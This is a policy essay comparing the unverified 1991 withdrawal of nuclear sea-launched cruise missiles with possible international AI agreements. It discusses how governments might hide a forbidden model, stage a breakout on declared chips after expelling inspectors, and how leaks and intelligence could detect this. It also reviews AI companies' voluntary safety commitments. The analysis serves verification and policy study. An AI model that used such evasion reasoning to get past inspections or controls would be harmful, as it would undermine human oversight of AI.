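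The withdrawal therefore made sense for the United States whether or not the Soviet Union copied it. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would have given up weapons it hardly needed, and it could redeploy them. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official known for opposing arms control agreements, also welcomed the move, but said there would "obviously" be second thoughts if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate.

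### From storage to a new missile

Russia kept asking for a formal limit. In RusNavy's *Issues of SLCM control*, a translated article from 2009, the retired Russian general Vladimir Belous says that Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki in March 1997 on the need to reduce and control SLCMs in the next round of START talks. In their joint statement, however, the presidents agreed only that experts would explore possible measures for these missiles as a separate issue. The two countries never concluded the planned treaty, START III.

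Meanwhile the United States gradually gave up its stored missiles. *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks, Part II* (Ford 2020) describes how this happened and why the government later changed its mind. Christopher Ford was a senior State Department official when he wrote the paper, which argues for a new missile.

| Year | What happened to American nuclear SLCMs |
|---|---|
| 1994 | The Clinton administration ends surface ships' ability to carry them; submarines keep it |
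| 2010 | The Obama administration decides to retire the nuclear Tomahawk |
| 2013 | By now the government has dismantled all the missile's warheads |
| 2018 | The Trump administration proposes a new missile, the SLCM-N |
| 2022 | The Biden administration proposes cancelling it |
| 2024 | The Navy opens a programme office for it after Congress keeps funding the work |

The Obama administration retired the Tomahawk because it thought the danger of war with Russia had greatly diminished. Ford argues for replacing it mainly because he judges the opposite. He also says Russia broke some of its promises from the early 1990s to eliminate shorter-range nuclear weapons. He doesn't say which ones or how the United States knew, and his charge isn't specifically about SLCMs on ships.

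Russia now has a larger and more modern force of missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Its ships have fired conventionally armed Kalibr land-attack cruise missiles at Syria and Ukraine, and American analysts consider the Kalibr dual-capable. Ford quotes an American intelligence assessment that Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons include some for ships. A foreign observer who sees a Kalibr loaded onto a frigate cannot tell which kind of warhead it carries, just as observers could not with Tomahawks in 1989.

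Experts told Responsible Statecraft that an adversary would also find it hard to distinguish the SLCM-N from a conventional missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* records other objections from the Biden administration. The administration thought that a low-yield warhead already on submarine-launched ballistic missiles was enough, and the Navy called the new missile "cost prohibitive".

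Congress has been the missile's most consistent supporter and has ordered the Navy to field it by 2032. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* reports that in 2026 the Navy planned to spend $2 billion on it in one year, up from $150 million the year before. That money came from a special budget law and appeared to cover several years of work. The administration then left the missile out of its regular budget request for fiscal 2027. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026), Senator Deb Fischer warned in May that the omission could make the Navy miss its deadline. The head of the agency that builds the warheads was less worried, saying in ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026) that the warhead was ahead of schedule and that he expected to request funds for fiscal 2028. The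 Senate Armed Services Committee has since backed the warhead in its defence bill for 2027.

The United States has therefore gone about 35 years without nuclear SLCMs at sea, and will probably go several more. No inspector has ever confirmed that Russia did the same. If the Navy deploys the new missile, it will not violate any treaty.

The end of the INF Treaty and New START, which both had plenty of inspections, doesn't show that inspections add little. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 58.7, New START 56.8, the INF Treaty 53.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. The scores depend on weights the team chose during a two-day workshop, and they measure how thorough the provisions are, not whether countries complied. An unverified promise can last a long time partly because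 nobody can prove that someone has broken it. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, even though the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while belonging to it.

### How much cheating a country can tolerate

A government that accepts an unverified limit has to decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. OTA thought that even a few hundred hidden SLCMs might not matter much while each side had thousands of strategic warheads and could already destroy the other.

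Belous disagrees. He estimates that a surprise attack by 50 to 60 nuclear SLCMs, launched from three or four submarines, could destroy all of a country's bombers on their airfields and its missile submarines in port, and disrupt its command system. A violation that small is well within the range OTA thought inspectors would miss.

OTA compared totals, and 60 is a small number beside 6,000, whereas Belous asked what 60 missiles could do if they arrived first and without warning. His scenario needs near-perfect surprise and leaves out the missile submarines at sea. As long as those submarines survive to retaliate, the attacker cannot expect to escape destruction, so OTA's conclusion is more convincing. It would be less convincing for a country that kept most of its weapons on a few airfields.

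With AI, as with missiles, the stricter the limits, the less cheating can be tolerated. Suppose two countries each have a million advanced chips running models of similar ability, and one secretly runs a forbidden model on another 10,000. If the forbidden model is only slightly better than the permitted ones, the violation adds about 1 percent to that country's computing and little to its power. If both countries have stopped developing AI, the same 10,000 chips might put the cheater well ahead. A complete halt therefore needs much better verification than a modest limit, even though a single violation is easier to prove under a halt.

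### One hidden copy

A cheater needs to hide only one copy of an AI model, whereas a single hidden missile is nearly harmless. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, points out that anyone who obtains a developer's weights can use them at negligible extra cost. The cheater need not have trained the model either. Scher thinks that AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-equipped state, so a government could sign an agreement in good faith, stop its own developers, and still be tempted to use a copy its spies had stolen.

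Running the copy takes chips, however. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, one chip could process about 2,000 tokens a second. Writing is several times slower than reading, so 500 is more realistic for new text. If each running copy writes 50 tokens a second, one chip supports about ten copies. The table uses these rough figures.

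| Hidden chips | Copies working at once | Tokens written in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 350 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 43 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 4.3 trillion |

Whether the first row is tolerable depends on the danger. A government would want the second or third row to replace a large research staff or attack thousands of networks at once, and a larger site is more likely to be found. But designing one pathogen might take only a few successful answers. Eighty copies working for a month could make many attempts, and laboratory work would soon become the limiting factor.

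Some harms need even less computing. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the computing required for several criminal uses of AI, including voice-cloning scams, deepfakes and networks of fake social media accounts. Ten V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017, would have exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign it considered, and a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars. No government would go to war over these crimes, but they show that for some uses no amount of hidden computing is small enough to ignore.

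### Breakout with permitted chips

Chips limit what a cheater can do with a hidden model, much as launchers limited the use of a hidden missile stockpile. But a country that gives up training new models will probably keep most of its chips to run its existing models, just as the US Navy kept its launchers for conventional missiles.

Suppose a government has 100,000 chips in declared data centres, all running permitted models under inspection, and one forbidden model on a drive in a safe. It orders the inspectors out, copies the forbidden model to the data centres and restarts the machines. By the next morning it could have about a million copies running, whereas a navy might have needed weeks to arm its whole fleet.

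Inspectors could hardly miss this, because they would be expelled, but by then the breakout would have begun. Other governments would need a response ready beforehand, and the obvious one is to store a forbidden model of their own. If every government reasons that way, all of them will hold such a model and none will run it, which is roughly how things stood with nuclear SLCMs after October 1991. That might be stable between two cautious governments, but it also creates several more places from which somebody could steal the weights.

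### Informers and spies

If inspectors can't find a hidden model, somebody who works on it may tell them. OTA's example was Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme. According to press reports, investigators found uranium particles in the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had released in 1990, which suggested that their captors had held them near an enrichment plant. An Iraqi defector later confirmed that the programme existed, and no inspection regime had planned for evidence from either the hostages' clothes or a defector.

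Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways of finding covert AI projects. Governments could make detection more likely by paying for information. Scher's model is the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people whose own government is the violator, Scher suggests asylum for them and their families.

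*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that people working on a secret AI project may be afraid of what they are building, a motive for leaking that missile workers mostly lacked. The draft agreement also relies on the possibility of a leak to deter governments from starting such a project.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. With ten people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent. With 100 people the chance is 63 percent, and with 1,000 a report is almost certain. Real projects would keep secrets better than this, because a government would pick loyal people, watch them and tell most of them very little.

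A hidden nuclear SLCM force would have needed guards, drivers, warhead technicians and crews. Running a copied model might take only a few engineers. Training a new one takes more people, but Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research, and they have no families who could be offered asylum. The method therefore works best now, while secret research still needs many people.

Intelligence agencies can also follow payments for chip rentals, notice which researchers have stopped publishing or changed jobs, and intercept messages. Scher warns that AI research is harder to spot than past secret weapons programmes, since data centres and chips are its only inputs with much physical presence. Another clue would be a country's public models improving faster than its declared chips and known methods can explain. That would justify asking questions, but researchers can't predict capability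 well enough to treat it as proof. Agencies would also learn nothing from it about a model that its owner never released.

Arms control treaties since SALT I have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites. The promises of 1991 contained no such rule, but matching AI promises could. For example, each government could promise not to hide the heat from its data centres and not to punish people who report violations to the other side, though it would be remarkable for any government to sign the second promise.

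### Defences that work even if the other side cheats

OTA recommended a warning system to guard against small numbers of hidden SLCMs, and the United States had once planned to build one of this kind. The Air Force wanted a network of over-the-horizon radars covering the sea to about 1,500 miles from the coast, which supporters thought could detect cruise missiles as well as bombers. By the time OTA published its report, the Air Force had cancelled full coverage, and the only working station, in Maine, was running part-time. Washington therefore had neither verification nor much of a defence, and relied on its judgment that an attack was very unlikely.

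For AI, the case for defence is strongest in network security. A bank that repairs a flaw in its software is safe from attacks through that flaw, whether they come from a permitted model, a forbidden one or a person. Defenders can use permitted models to find flaws first. They don't need to know whether a rival is cheating, and the repairs are useful even if none is. However, a model may find a flaw in minutes while a hospital can take months to install the repair, and a hidden model more capable than the permitted ones would find flaws they had missed.

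Biological defences are slower still. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences no matter who designed them, which helps against amateurs but not against state laboratories, which can make their own DNA. Vaccines and better ventilation would help against any pathogen, including natural ones, but they take years and a great deal of money.

These measures let a country tolerate more cheating, much as surviving submarines did. They don't help if the hidden model is used mainly to produce better models.

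### Companies that promised to stop

AI companies have made promises that resemble Bush's. The promises are voluntary, outsiders have no right to check most of them, and the companies can change them at any time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

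Their record since then is mixed. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for models that could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model was that dangerous. This is the best evidence that a conditional promise can work, because the company acted when the condition might have been met.

Companies were late in keeping other promises. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft framework by the deadline, then missed its own date for the final version, which appeared in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

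The more important changes concerned what a company would do if its rivals were less cautious. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. It replaced the commitment with published safety plans and regular risk reports.

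Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it also explains why these promises are weaker than the one Bush made. Bush could keep his promise whatever Moscow did, because the Navy hardly wanted the missiles. A company that stops training may lose its customers, investors and best researchers to a rival within months. The companies have mostly kept the promises that required extra work or a short delay, but two of the leading ones have rewritten the promises that might have made them fall behind.
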